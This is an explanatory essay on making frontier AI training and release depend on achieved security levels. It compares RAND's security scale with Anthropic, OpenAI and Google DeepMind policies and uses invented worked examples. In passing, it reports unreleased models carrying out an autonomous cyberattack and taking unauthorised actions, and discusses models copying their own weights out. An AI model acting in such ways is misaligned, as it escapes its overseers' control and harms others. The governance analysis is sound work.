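# Making frontier AI training and release depend on the security a developer has achieved

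## What a security condition is

A security condition is a rule that lets an AI developer train or release a model only if the developer has achieved a stated level of security. The developer has to secure the model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training, which hold almost everything it can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers can use the models without getting the weights. Anyone who gets the weights can run and change the model without the company's involvement. Security conditions began to appear in 2023 in AI companies' own voluntary policies, on the reasoning that a developer should not build a dangerous model before being able to protect it.

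### What a thief gets

Training a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current ability) costs a great deal, but running it costs little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND that gave this field most of its vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Both models are now old, but the gap between these costs makes theft attractive, because someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) skips the data collection, research and training run and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought a thief might be able to work this out from the weights.

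Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so they are hard to move unnoticed. Most people who use a model at work also never need to read the weights file directly.

Developers have two main ways to stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon. They train it to refuse, and they use filters and monitoring to catch bad requests. The filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. Refusal training is part of the stolen weights, but a thief can undo it with more training. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, could almost certainly remove such safeguards for less than 1% of the original training cost. On the GPT-4 figure,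 that is at most $780,000. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, though a company has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own safeguards. A developer deciding how well to guard a model therefore has to consider what the model knows and can do, regardless of what the finished product refuses, which is why Anthropic defined its danger levels that way.

The developer also cannot get a stolen model back. If a customer misuses a model that the developer hosts, the developer can close the account, patch the flaw or withdraw the model. None of these steps affects a copy on someone else's machines, and the thief can make more copies. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) describes the same problem with models that developers publish openly. Nobody can recall them, and users may be able to remove the safeguards and add new abilities. RAND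 counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

### Attackers and security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who might attack. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and access behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that each should stop. The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five attacker definitions in full and adds a parallel scale for protecting research ideas. To distinguish the two scales, it renames RAND's levels for model weights WSL1 to WSL5.

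| Attacker class | Rough size of the operation | Example | Level that should stop it | A measure typical of that level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying well-known tricks | SL1 | Staff log in with a second factor as well as a password |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A lone hacker looking for an easy target | SL2 | Weights sit only on servers, never on laptops |
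| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | A criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency | SL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system |
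| OC5 | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | One of the few operations a leading cyber power cares about most | SL5 | Weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a skilled hacking group that launches untargeted attacks belongs in OC2 on that occasion, even if it could mount much more serious ones. Insiders share a class with crime syndicates because the two cost about the same to defend against, although the defences only partly overlap. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3.

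The definitions become more qualified at higher levels. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs. An SL4 system can likely stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, though some would still succeed. RAND described an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one.

To reach a security level, a developer has to defend against many kinds of attack. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority. They include outdated software, bribery, stolen passwords and armed break-ins. RAND also had experts score how feasible each one is for each class of attacker. Many of these are independent routes to the same file, so a developer that encrypts the weights well but forgets a second copy on a poorly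 guarded machine is, in practice, only as secure as that machine.

The scale is based on expert opinion, chiefly interviews with 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL2 is therefore much firmer than a claim to have reached SL4. RAND also warned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

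RAND also left open which models need which level on the scale. A security condition specifies the level a model needs and ties it to a decision about training or release.

### The five parts

A security condition needs a trigger, which is the fact about a model that makes the rule apply. It also needs a required level of security, evidence that the developer has reached that level, someone to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and a consequence if it is not. The evidence must concern the developer's security posture, meaning the protection already in place rather than the protection it hopes to have by launch.

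Tarnwick, an invented company, has a rule whose trigger is a model's ability to guide a person with an undergraduate biology degree through making a dangerous virus. Tarnwick tests for this ability on checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saves during training. The required level is SL3, because the company is worried about terrorists and criminals getting this ability and thinks that foreign intelligence services would gain little from it. As evidence, Tarnwick must have a recent break-in test by an outside firm and an inventory of every copy of the weights. The chief security officer decides, and the head of product has no vote. If the evidence falls short, training stops and every checkpoint moves to an isolated network.

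Two months into a training run, a checkpoint passes the virus test. The outside testers fail to break into the main storage, but the inventory includes a copy that an engineer left on a research server, where 300 employees can read it. Any of them could steal it, so Tarnwick is not at SL3, and the security officer stops the run. Training resumes nine days later, after staff have deleted the copy and locked down the server, and the testers have tried again and failed.

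Real cases will be messier, but the invented example suggests why a developer should settle all five parts beforehand. If nobody had been named to decide, the head of product would have had a decent argument that one stray copy was too minor to delay the launch. Without an agreed consequence, the developer would have added the stray copy to a list of repairs and continued training, making the model more worth stealing.

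Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has all five parts. One trigger was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the company could not show that a model was below this threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. The required level was the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. The evidence was a written report arguing that the company had met the standard. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had. If they found that it had not, Anthropic would use temporary measures that gave equal protection or, if that was not possible, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

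Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and SL3 cover different attackers. Anthropic left insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that handle the weights out of ASL-3, whereas OC3, the attacker category RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, includes insiders as well placed as a senior member of the research team.

### Where the idea came from

Security conditions took shape within a few weeks in the autumn of 2023. ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and has since renamed itself METR, had been advising companies on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic's policy was the first, and took effect on September 19. Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and said the policy's levels were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. Under the policy, Anthropic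 would pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them.

A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the idea in general terms. Its leading example was a model that could increase the risk from bioweapons. A developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft before it could safely build such a model, and monitoring and restrictions before it let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If a developer found it had such a model without that security, it should protect the weights as well as it could and build no more like it until its security was strong enough.

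METR wanted every RSP to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These overlap heavily with the five parts above, but none is devoted to testing whether the protections work. "Evaluation" meant testing the model for dangerous abilities. Only the accountability heading covered whether the protections work, which METR said outsiders should be able to verify.

The UK government published its paper in October, ahead of the AI safety summit it hosted on November 1 and 2. The paper listed practices companies could adopt but required none of them. They included setting risk thresholds in advance, tying specific protections to each threshold and preparing to pause if those protections were missing. The paper gave more detail than METR on two points. It said that thresholds should rest on observations specific enough that different people with the same information would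 agree on whether a model had met them, and that companies might make named individuals accountable for the key decisions.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eleven of the twelve contain measures to secure weights, but only eight contain conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere and xAI have the security measures but not the conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI do have conditions for halting deployment, so their policies lack a consequence for training, the stage at which METR's bioweapons example places the need for security. The count predates Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite that took effect in February.

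### Theft and containment

The 2023 documents group together two dangers that call for different protection. Anthropic used "containment risks" to mean the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, such as someone stealing it and using it to make weapons, or the model escaping on its own while the company is using it internally. Anthropic planned one set of "containment measures" for both. METR likewise wanted strong security around any model able to copy itself and gather resources in the wild, to stop an attacker, or potentially the model itself, from getting the weights out.

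Some defences work against both theft and misbehaviour by the model itself. A cap on how fast data can leave the building, for example, slows both a thief and a model trying to copy itself out. But unlike a thief, a model is already inside the developer's systems, with whatever tools and permissions the developer gave it. It could also do damage without taking its weights anywhere, such as by misusing an account it has legitimate access to. RAND's scale covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights, so a developer at SL4 has shown very little about whether it can contain a model that acts without authorisation.

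Theft and self-copying also need different remedies. METR thought that, in the longer run, assurance of a model's alignment (that it reliably does what its developers intend) might replace some of the security around a self-copying model. Such assurance does almost nothing to protect against theft, because whoever steals a well-behaved model can retrain it to behave badly.

A pause in training can both prevent the creation of a more valuable target for theft and keep a possibly uncontrolled model from becoming more capable, but the two purposes have separate grounds for ending the pause. Anthropic thought theft was the main worry at the ASL-3 level, because a model at that level would be unlikely to get past even simple measures meant to stop it from stealing its own weights. A developer that pauses at that level therefore mostly needs better security before it resumes. If the model could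 get past those measures, the developer would also have to show that it can control the model.

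## Why theft risk starts during training

Model weights can be stolen as soon as the first checkpoint exists. Theft becomes a serious risk once a checkpoint can do something dangerous or needs only a little more work to get there. Release is the easiest point at which to enforce a security condition, because it has a date and the company already has to decide whether to go ahead. But if someone copies the weights in March, a security review in September can't secure the stolen copy.

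Sixteen AI companies accepted a weak version of this argument at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They agreed to assess their models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). That wording lets each company decide when an earlier assessment is appropriate.

### Where the weights are before release

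A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of those chips fail. The training software therefore saves checkpoints at regular intervals so that engineers can restart from the last good one. Other teams tend to copy these checkpoints. One team loads a copy onto its own machines to test for dangerous abilities, for example, while another fine-tunes a second copy.

RAND listed five environments in which a developer has to protect weights, and three of them exist before release: training, research and internal deployment (the company's own use of the model). Research is probably the hardest of the three to secure. The copy-resistant software that SL3 calls for suits people who only need to ask the model questions, but code that trains or fine-tunes a model has to read and rewrite the weights themselves, and researchers change that code constantly.

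Internal deployment can begin well before the public hears of a model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), dated April 7, six weeks later. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. GPT-4 was not dangerous by the standards of today's frameworks, but a dangerous model tested for that long would be worth stealing the whole time.

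Internal use also puts a model close to sensitive systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the jobs that developers give such models, including AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's infrastructure. It also reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal security and agent-monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that anyone could have taken the weights, and Rein was not an outsider breaking in. Still, three weeks of one person's time is a small effort on RAND's scale of attackers.

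Some models may never be released. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One interviewee predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it private and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. A security condition that applied only at release would never cover these internal models, which would be the most worth stealing.

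### What a thief can do with an unfinished model

A checkpoint saved at any point in training is a model that can be run. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge from a very large amount of text. They then train it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse dangerous requests. Someone who steals a pretraining checkpoint therefore gets a model that has not been trained to refuse. This saves the thief only a little work, because refusals are easy to remove from a finished model.

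*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites evidence that the larger a model is, the more dangerous ability its safeguards hold back. It recommends that developers consider this when they choose a model's size, before training starts. The advice is for companies that plan to publish their weights, but theft leaves a developer in much the same position. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares theft with open release and adds that a thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

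A thief can also continue the training, and how far depends on the thief's resources. Suppose a run costs $78 million, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4, and someone steals a checkpoint after 90% of that has been spent. Finishing the run would cost about $7.8 million, plus the chips and engineers. A government could manage that. Most criminal groups could not, but they could afford a short round of fine-tuning. A checkpoint therefore becomes worth stealing earlier for a state with its own data centres than for a terrorist group, which would need one that cheap fine-tuning could make useful.

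In its 2025 policy, Anthropic accounted for some of this risk in its tests for dangerous abilities. Testers had to assume that theft was possible, so they used versions of the model without safety training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Anthropic also left a margin in case someone stole the model in the months after a test and developed it past a capability threshold. The margin covered only techniques available to a moderately resourced group, so it would not have covered a state that finished the training run. Anthropic acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

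### How Anthropic and OpenAI time their safeguards

An unreleased model has no customers, so it doesn't yet need the filters and account checks that guard against customer misuse, but it can still be stolen. Security therefore has to be in place earlier than most protections against misuse, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both written this order into their policies.

Anthropic had one standard for security, which applied "from development to deployment", and another for safe use by customers and staff. Under a footnote to its 2025 policy, training could continue if the company met the ASL-3 Security Standard, even if it had not met the ASL-3 standard for deployment. The policy set conditions for storing a model as well as deploying it, so weights that nobody was using still needed adequate protection.

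OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the same order. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI then requires security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse only before deployment. A model that could create an unprecedented kind of threat reaches the Critical threshold and needs both during development. OpenAI had not yet specified what protection would be enough for a Critical model, so it committed to halt further development until it had.

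The two companies' rules for models that can do AI research separate security from misuse even more clearly. For a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. OpenAI required only security controls at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Neither company seems to have been mainly worried about what customers would do with such a model.

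OpenAI's rule could miss a High model during development, however. The rule requires security controls during development if a model is High, but OpenAI committed to testing every covered model only before deployment. It would test a checkpoint earlier if its forecasts suggested a severe risk before release, and it planned to start work on safeguards once a model looked likely to cross a threshold. But if the forecasts were too low, a model could be High for months before anyone found out.

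Anthropic has since described security measures it took before release. A spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security work, and moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't show how much harder the weights became to steal.

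### Counting the months

Suppose that Tarnwick, the invented company, has a checkpoint that becomes dangerous seven months before release. It retires the model 14 months after release and deletes every copy, so the weights are worth stealing for 21 months. Suppose also that the chance of theft is a steady 6% a year. The chance that nobody has stolen the weights after *t* months is 0.94 raised to the power *t*/12, and the chance of theft is whatever remains:

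- Before release: 1 − 0.94^(7/12), or about 3.5%.
- Over all 21 months: 1 − 0.94^(21/12), or about 10.3%.

A rule that Tarnwick applied only at release would miss a third of the exposure time and about a third of the risk.

Upgrading security earlier also lowers the risk of theft. Suppose Tarnwick can cut the yearly chance of theft from 6% to 3%. If it does this on release day, the chance of theft over the whole period falls from 10.3% to about 6.9%. If it does this seven months earlier, when the checkpoint first becomes dangerous, the chance falls to about 5.2%.

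The 6% is made up, and there is little history to base a better number on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral cases that RAND counted were leaks. A steady rate is also a simplification, since a company's defences and its attackers both change over 21 months. The result also depends heavily on when the checkpoint becomes dangerous. If that had happened only one month before release, the chance of theft in that month would have been about 0.5%, and a rule applied at release would have missed very little of the risk.

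### Code and ideas can leak earlier

A developer has the methods for a training run before the run produces any weights. In a 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better way to clean training data or a change to the structure of the model. It might exist as code, as an internal document or just as something a few researchers know.

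These insights can be very valuable to a rival. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that stole a year's worth of insights could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. It could also use them again in its next model. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

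Many of the defences that protect weights do little to protect insights. A cap on how fast data can leave a building seriously hinders someone copying terabytes, but an employee can reveal a training trick in a single sentence. Research code and what staff remember can hardly be confined to servers the way weights can. The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, six of which apply only to insights, such as reading over someone's shoulder or coaxing information out of an employee. The 20 experts RAND consulted judged several methods feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including using exposed passwords and going through former employees.

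A developer can therefore have strong security for its weights and weak security for its insights. RAND gives the example of a company at level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, which it thought could be reasonable if the company believed attackers were more interested in the weights. The reverse makes less sense, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

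Strong protection for ideas also restricts people much more than strong protection for a file does. At the highest level, RAND's measures include on-site living quarters, limits on travel and a ban on remote work on protected insights. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be costly, but disagreed about when the benefits would justify them.

Whether a security condition should cover insights depends on the thief it is meant to stop. A group planning a biological attack would gain far more from finished weights than from a training recipe, which is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to follow it. A state or a rival company could use the recipe straight away. Some techniques for improving a finished model are exceptions, because they are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a model that is already public. As a rough rule, though, a condition aimed at terrorists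 can concentrate on weights, while one meant to stop a rival state from catching up must also protect the research, starting before the training run.

### Limits of the argument

Most early checkpoints are harmless. A model a few days into training can barely write a paragraph, and guarding it like a finished frontier model would waste money and slow research. Security needs to be in place by the first dangerous checkpoint, which may come late in the run, but the developer has to find out when that is. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full round of tests when a model's effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as raw computation, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. A model could cross a threshold between tests. The six-month rule also applied to existing models, because people keep finding ways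 to get more out of the same weights. A harmless checkpoint may become dangerous after it is archived, which is a good reason to delete the ones nobody needs.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a different doubt, about whether weights will stay so valuable. If developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead get better results by using far more computation each time a model runs, a thief saves a training cost that is falling about fourfold a year but still has to pay the large cost of running the model. This is a fair point about a thief who wants to serve millions of users, but it applies less to a group that needs help with one weapon and might run the model for only a few weeks. Even where the argument holds, weights would be less valuable both before and after release, so it gives no reason to delay security until release.

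Release also gives attackers new targets, such as the servers that handle customers' requests. If the yearly chance of theft in Tarnwick's case doubled to 12% at release, the chance over all 21 months would be about 16.9%, and the 3.5% from before release would make up about a fifth of it. That increase is a reason for a second check at release, but the 3.5% chance of theft before release would remain.

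The most serious limit is that some dangers during training do not involve theft. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, detected in July 2026. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. According to Mills, these models were unreleased. The attack did not require anyone to steal them. Anthropic has dealt with a related problem in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on practice tasks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused the riskier practice environments for its unreleased models for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. Some environments were to stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand.

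These cases strengthen the argument for safeguards during training but weaken the idea in Anthropic's footnote that security against theft is enough for training to continue. OpenAI had partly allowed for this in 2025, when it required safeguards against models with High ability in cyberattacks acting on their own before any large-scale internal deployment. But the July attack came out of internal testing, which a rule about large-scale deployment may not cover.

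## Setting the security required at each capability level

To protect a model during training, a developer has to know how much security the model will need, preferably before training starts. Under most published frameworks, developers work this out in roughly the same way. They name a dangerous capability, ask which attackers would gain most from stealing a model that has it, and require security that would stop those attackers.

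The security a model requires depends on how much stealing it would add to what an attacker can already do, so a modest improvement in a model can call for a very large improvement in security. Tarnwick, the invented company, needed only SL3 when its model could do no more than guide biology graduates. If its next model could design new pathogens, state weapons programmes would have a reason to steal it, and the requirement would rise to SL4 or higher.

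Anthropic's 2025 policy set out an ASL-3 Security Standard that required protection against attackers including hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic could exclude these attackers only if it confirmed that the model was well short of the next capability threshold, because a model below that point should not make them much more dangerous.

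The procedure's weak point is that the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal gang with no interest in biology might steal a model's weights to sell them, or might publish them if the developer refuses to pay a ransom. So the developer also has to consider attackers who would only pass the weights on.

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude all insiders with access to the weights runs into this problem. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to cause this, and added that few employees could steal the weights. That is a fair reason to think insider theft is unlikely, but it doesn't limit the harm, since one employee could post the weights for everyone.

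### The tables side by side

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a table that pairs capabilities with security. Anthropic's 2025 table set requirements for the company itself. The table that replaced it, in a version dated July 8, 2026, lists recommendations for the whole industry beside Anthropic's own plans. OpenAI's table dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it would revise the framework. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses RAND's security levels directly.

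The thresholds in each row below are similar but not identical.

| What the model can do | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Anthropic's advice to the industry, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with modest skills or resources make biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 | High controls | SL2 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help experts make new kinds of these weapons | ASL-4 expected | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | No separate level | Roughly SL4 |
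| Carry out or greatly assist serious cyberattacks | No level set | High controls, or a halt at Critical | SL2 | No threshold |
| Speed up AI research | ASL-3 | High controls | SL3 | No threshold |
| Fully automate AI research, or transform its pace | At least ASL-4 | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | SL4 | Roughly SL4 |

The companies disagree even about the most familiar danger, a model that helps amateurs make a known weapon. Google DeepMind chose SL2 because the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and are unlikely to manage a serious theft. Anthropic's 2025 standard also had to protect against organised crime and corporate espionage. Its 2026 advice to the industry is less demanding and focuses on individuals and fairly small teams. It gives central control over outside applications and software updates as an example of a precaution. This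 is close to Anthropic's description of ASL-2, its older baseline, although the company plans to keep its own protections at ASL-3 or better.

SL2 looks low for such a model, because an organised criminal group could probably breach it and sell the stolen weights. Google DeepMind's argument holds only if these groups would not try to steal the weights, or would keep them to themselves.

The attackers who would gain most from a model that is good at hacking are often the ones best able to steal it. That would suggest a high security requirement for cyber capabilities, but Google DeepMind recommends SL2 and Anthropic has never set a level. In 2025 Anthropic put cyber operations on a list of capabilities to investigate further, partly because similar abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. OpenAI is stricter, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that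 the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold did so in this category.

OpenAI's table leaves out the middle step of the procedure. It describes the harm OpenAI fears from each capability, but its list of High security controls doesn't specify which class of attacker the controls should stop. The same list covers a model that helps novices make known weapons and one that speeds up OpenAI's own research, although rival companies and states would want the second far more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, has the same gap. It sorts most of the risks it covers into three tiers, but gives a single set of protections for unreleased weights, including encryption and approval by several people, without linking any of them to a tier.

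In 2025, the security standards for the highest capability levels were largely unwritten. Anthropic had yet to write its ASL-4 standard, and promised to describe it before training or deploying a model that needed it. OpenAI had no standard for Critical models either. This is understandable, since the dangers seemed some way off, but the highest levels of security take the longest to build, and security teams can't start until the standards are written.

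### When the level depends on other actors

Anthropic's 2026 recommendations call for roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models, which they define by two thresholds. A model meets the first if it can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in developing new biological or chemical weapons, working with a team that has, say, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes. It meets the second if it can automate research in a field where fast progress could upset the balance of power. Of these fields, Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research, which it expects to be easier to measure and closer to what models are already good at.

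SL4 is only approximate. Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers in an industry-wide regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, presumably because they would all be following the same safety rules.

On this reasoning, diplomacy could change how much security developers need. If every leading cyber power joined a regime with real inspections, the strongest outsider might be a criminal group, and SL3 could be enough. If one of those powers stayed out, developers would have to plan for its top-priority operations, which only SL5 is meant to stop. Both cases are extrapolations, since Anthropic gives only the SL4 figure. The idea also requires a strict reading of "credible", because a government could join and keep spying.

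Even without that complication, SL4 seems too low for Anthropic's stated goal, which is that stealing a model that automates research should not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by the most capable states. SL4 is meant to defend against those states' routine operations, but they could easily make stealing such a model a top priority, which would call for SL5. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024, so Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because it is the highest level a company could hope to reach.

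Anthropic seems to see the problem. Its plans include "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. In its 2025 policy, it also warned that a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress might need more than ASL-4.

The 2026 recommendations are also much stricter about insiders than ASL-3 was. At the automated-research threshold, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest access could not do much more harm. The controls would also have to apply to the chief executive.

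### One model in all four columns

Suppose that Tarnwick leads the field and has a model that can do all of its researchers' work about as well as they can, but at three times the cost. Experiments still have to wait for chips, so AI progress is only 1.5 times as fast as before.

Under Anthropic's 2025 thresholds, the model would require ASL-3, because it can clearly replace an entry-level researcher. ASL-4 applied to a model that could produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth would be 35², or 1,225-fold, which it rounded to 1,000. Tarnwick's 18 months' worth is 35^1.5, or about 207-fold, which is below the ASL-4 threshold.

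**OpenAI (2025), High controls**

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. This definition is narrower than OpenAI's description of the threshold as fully automated AI research. Tarnwick's model meets neither condition.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 thresholds, this model would require SL3 security. It seems to meet the lower threshold, a substantial acceleration in AI progress. It probably doesn't meet the higher one, which is the ability to replace any of Google's AI research teams at roughly comparable cost, because it would cost three times as much.

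In 2026, Anthropic recommended roughly SL4 security for any model that can replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

The same weights might therefore need a standard that doesn't cover targeted attacks by states, or one that should stop most of them. A year later, the model might be cheaper than the researchers, with new generations arriving every four weeks instead of every five months. If that pace lasts, the model crosses the top threshold in every column. Google DeepMind and Anthropic's 2026 advice then call for SL4, Anthropic's 2025 policy for at least ASL-4, and OpenAI's framework for a halt. So much of the disagreement in the first case was about when the highest requirement should begin.

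Of the four, Anthropic's 2026 cost limit makes the most sense for security. A developer may see little point in paying three times as much for the same research, but a government that can't hire those researchers might gladly pay it. A model can be very valuable to a thief well before it makes commercial sense to its owner.

The same objection applies to the other way of crossing Anthropic's 2026 threshold, a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In July 2026 the company clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its reason was that the existing trend might simply continue. But a thief with more chips might not face whatever was slowing the developer down.

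Both triggers may also come too late for a security team that needs years to prepare. Anthropic's 2025 policy had an earlier marker. The company aimed to be at or close to ASL-3 security by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The 2026 version has no equivalent, though Anthropic acknowledges that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

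### Lists of controls and outcome standards

Once a developer has chosen a security level, it can give its engineers a list of controls to implement, such as encrypting the weights and requiring two people to approve any access. Or it can set an outcome, such as stopping a criminal group with ten skilled members and $1 million, and let the engineers work out how to achieve it.

An auditor can check most items on a list of security controls in an afternoon, and two auditors will usually agree on the results. OpenAI's controls for models with High capability, for example, include multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and security staff on call around the clock. But a company could have every control on the list without knowing which attackers it can stop.

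Lists also go out of date. In August 2026, after one of its tests led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced stronger isolation for software that its models write and tighter separation between research systems and the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported better encryption of model weights. But the April 2025 list already included isolation, network controls and encryption. OpenAI could have complied with it before and after the upgrade, so the list was too vague to show that security needed to improve. A more precise list would have tied the company to the best practice of April 2025.

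Anthropic gradually gave up detailed lists of security measures. The 2024 version of its policy replaced specific ASL-3 measures with an overall standard and criteria for meeting it, such as a model of likely threats and independent testing. It kept one numerical expectation, that 5–10% of employees would work on security or related tasks. That figure is easy to check, but it measures effort rather than protection. By 2026, Anthropic had concluded that lists for future models were "overly rigid" and that developers should instead make a strong argument about the risk.

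An outcome standard stays current as attackers improve. AI tools that automate hacking, for example, let an attacker do more with a given budget, so a developer that could stop a $1 million operation in 2024 might fail to stop one in 2026 even if its security hadn't changed. The developer would then no longer meet the outcome standard, even though it still satisfied an old list of required controls.

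The drawback of an outcome standard is that somebody has to judge what counts as "highly protected" or "a strong argument", and at present that is usually the company. Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and would prefer outside bodies to decide. A company can also weaken an outcome standard by redefining the attackers it covers. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it excluded more insiders, and it didn't have to name any control it was dropping.

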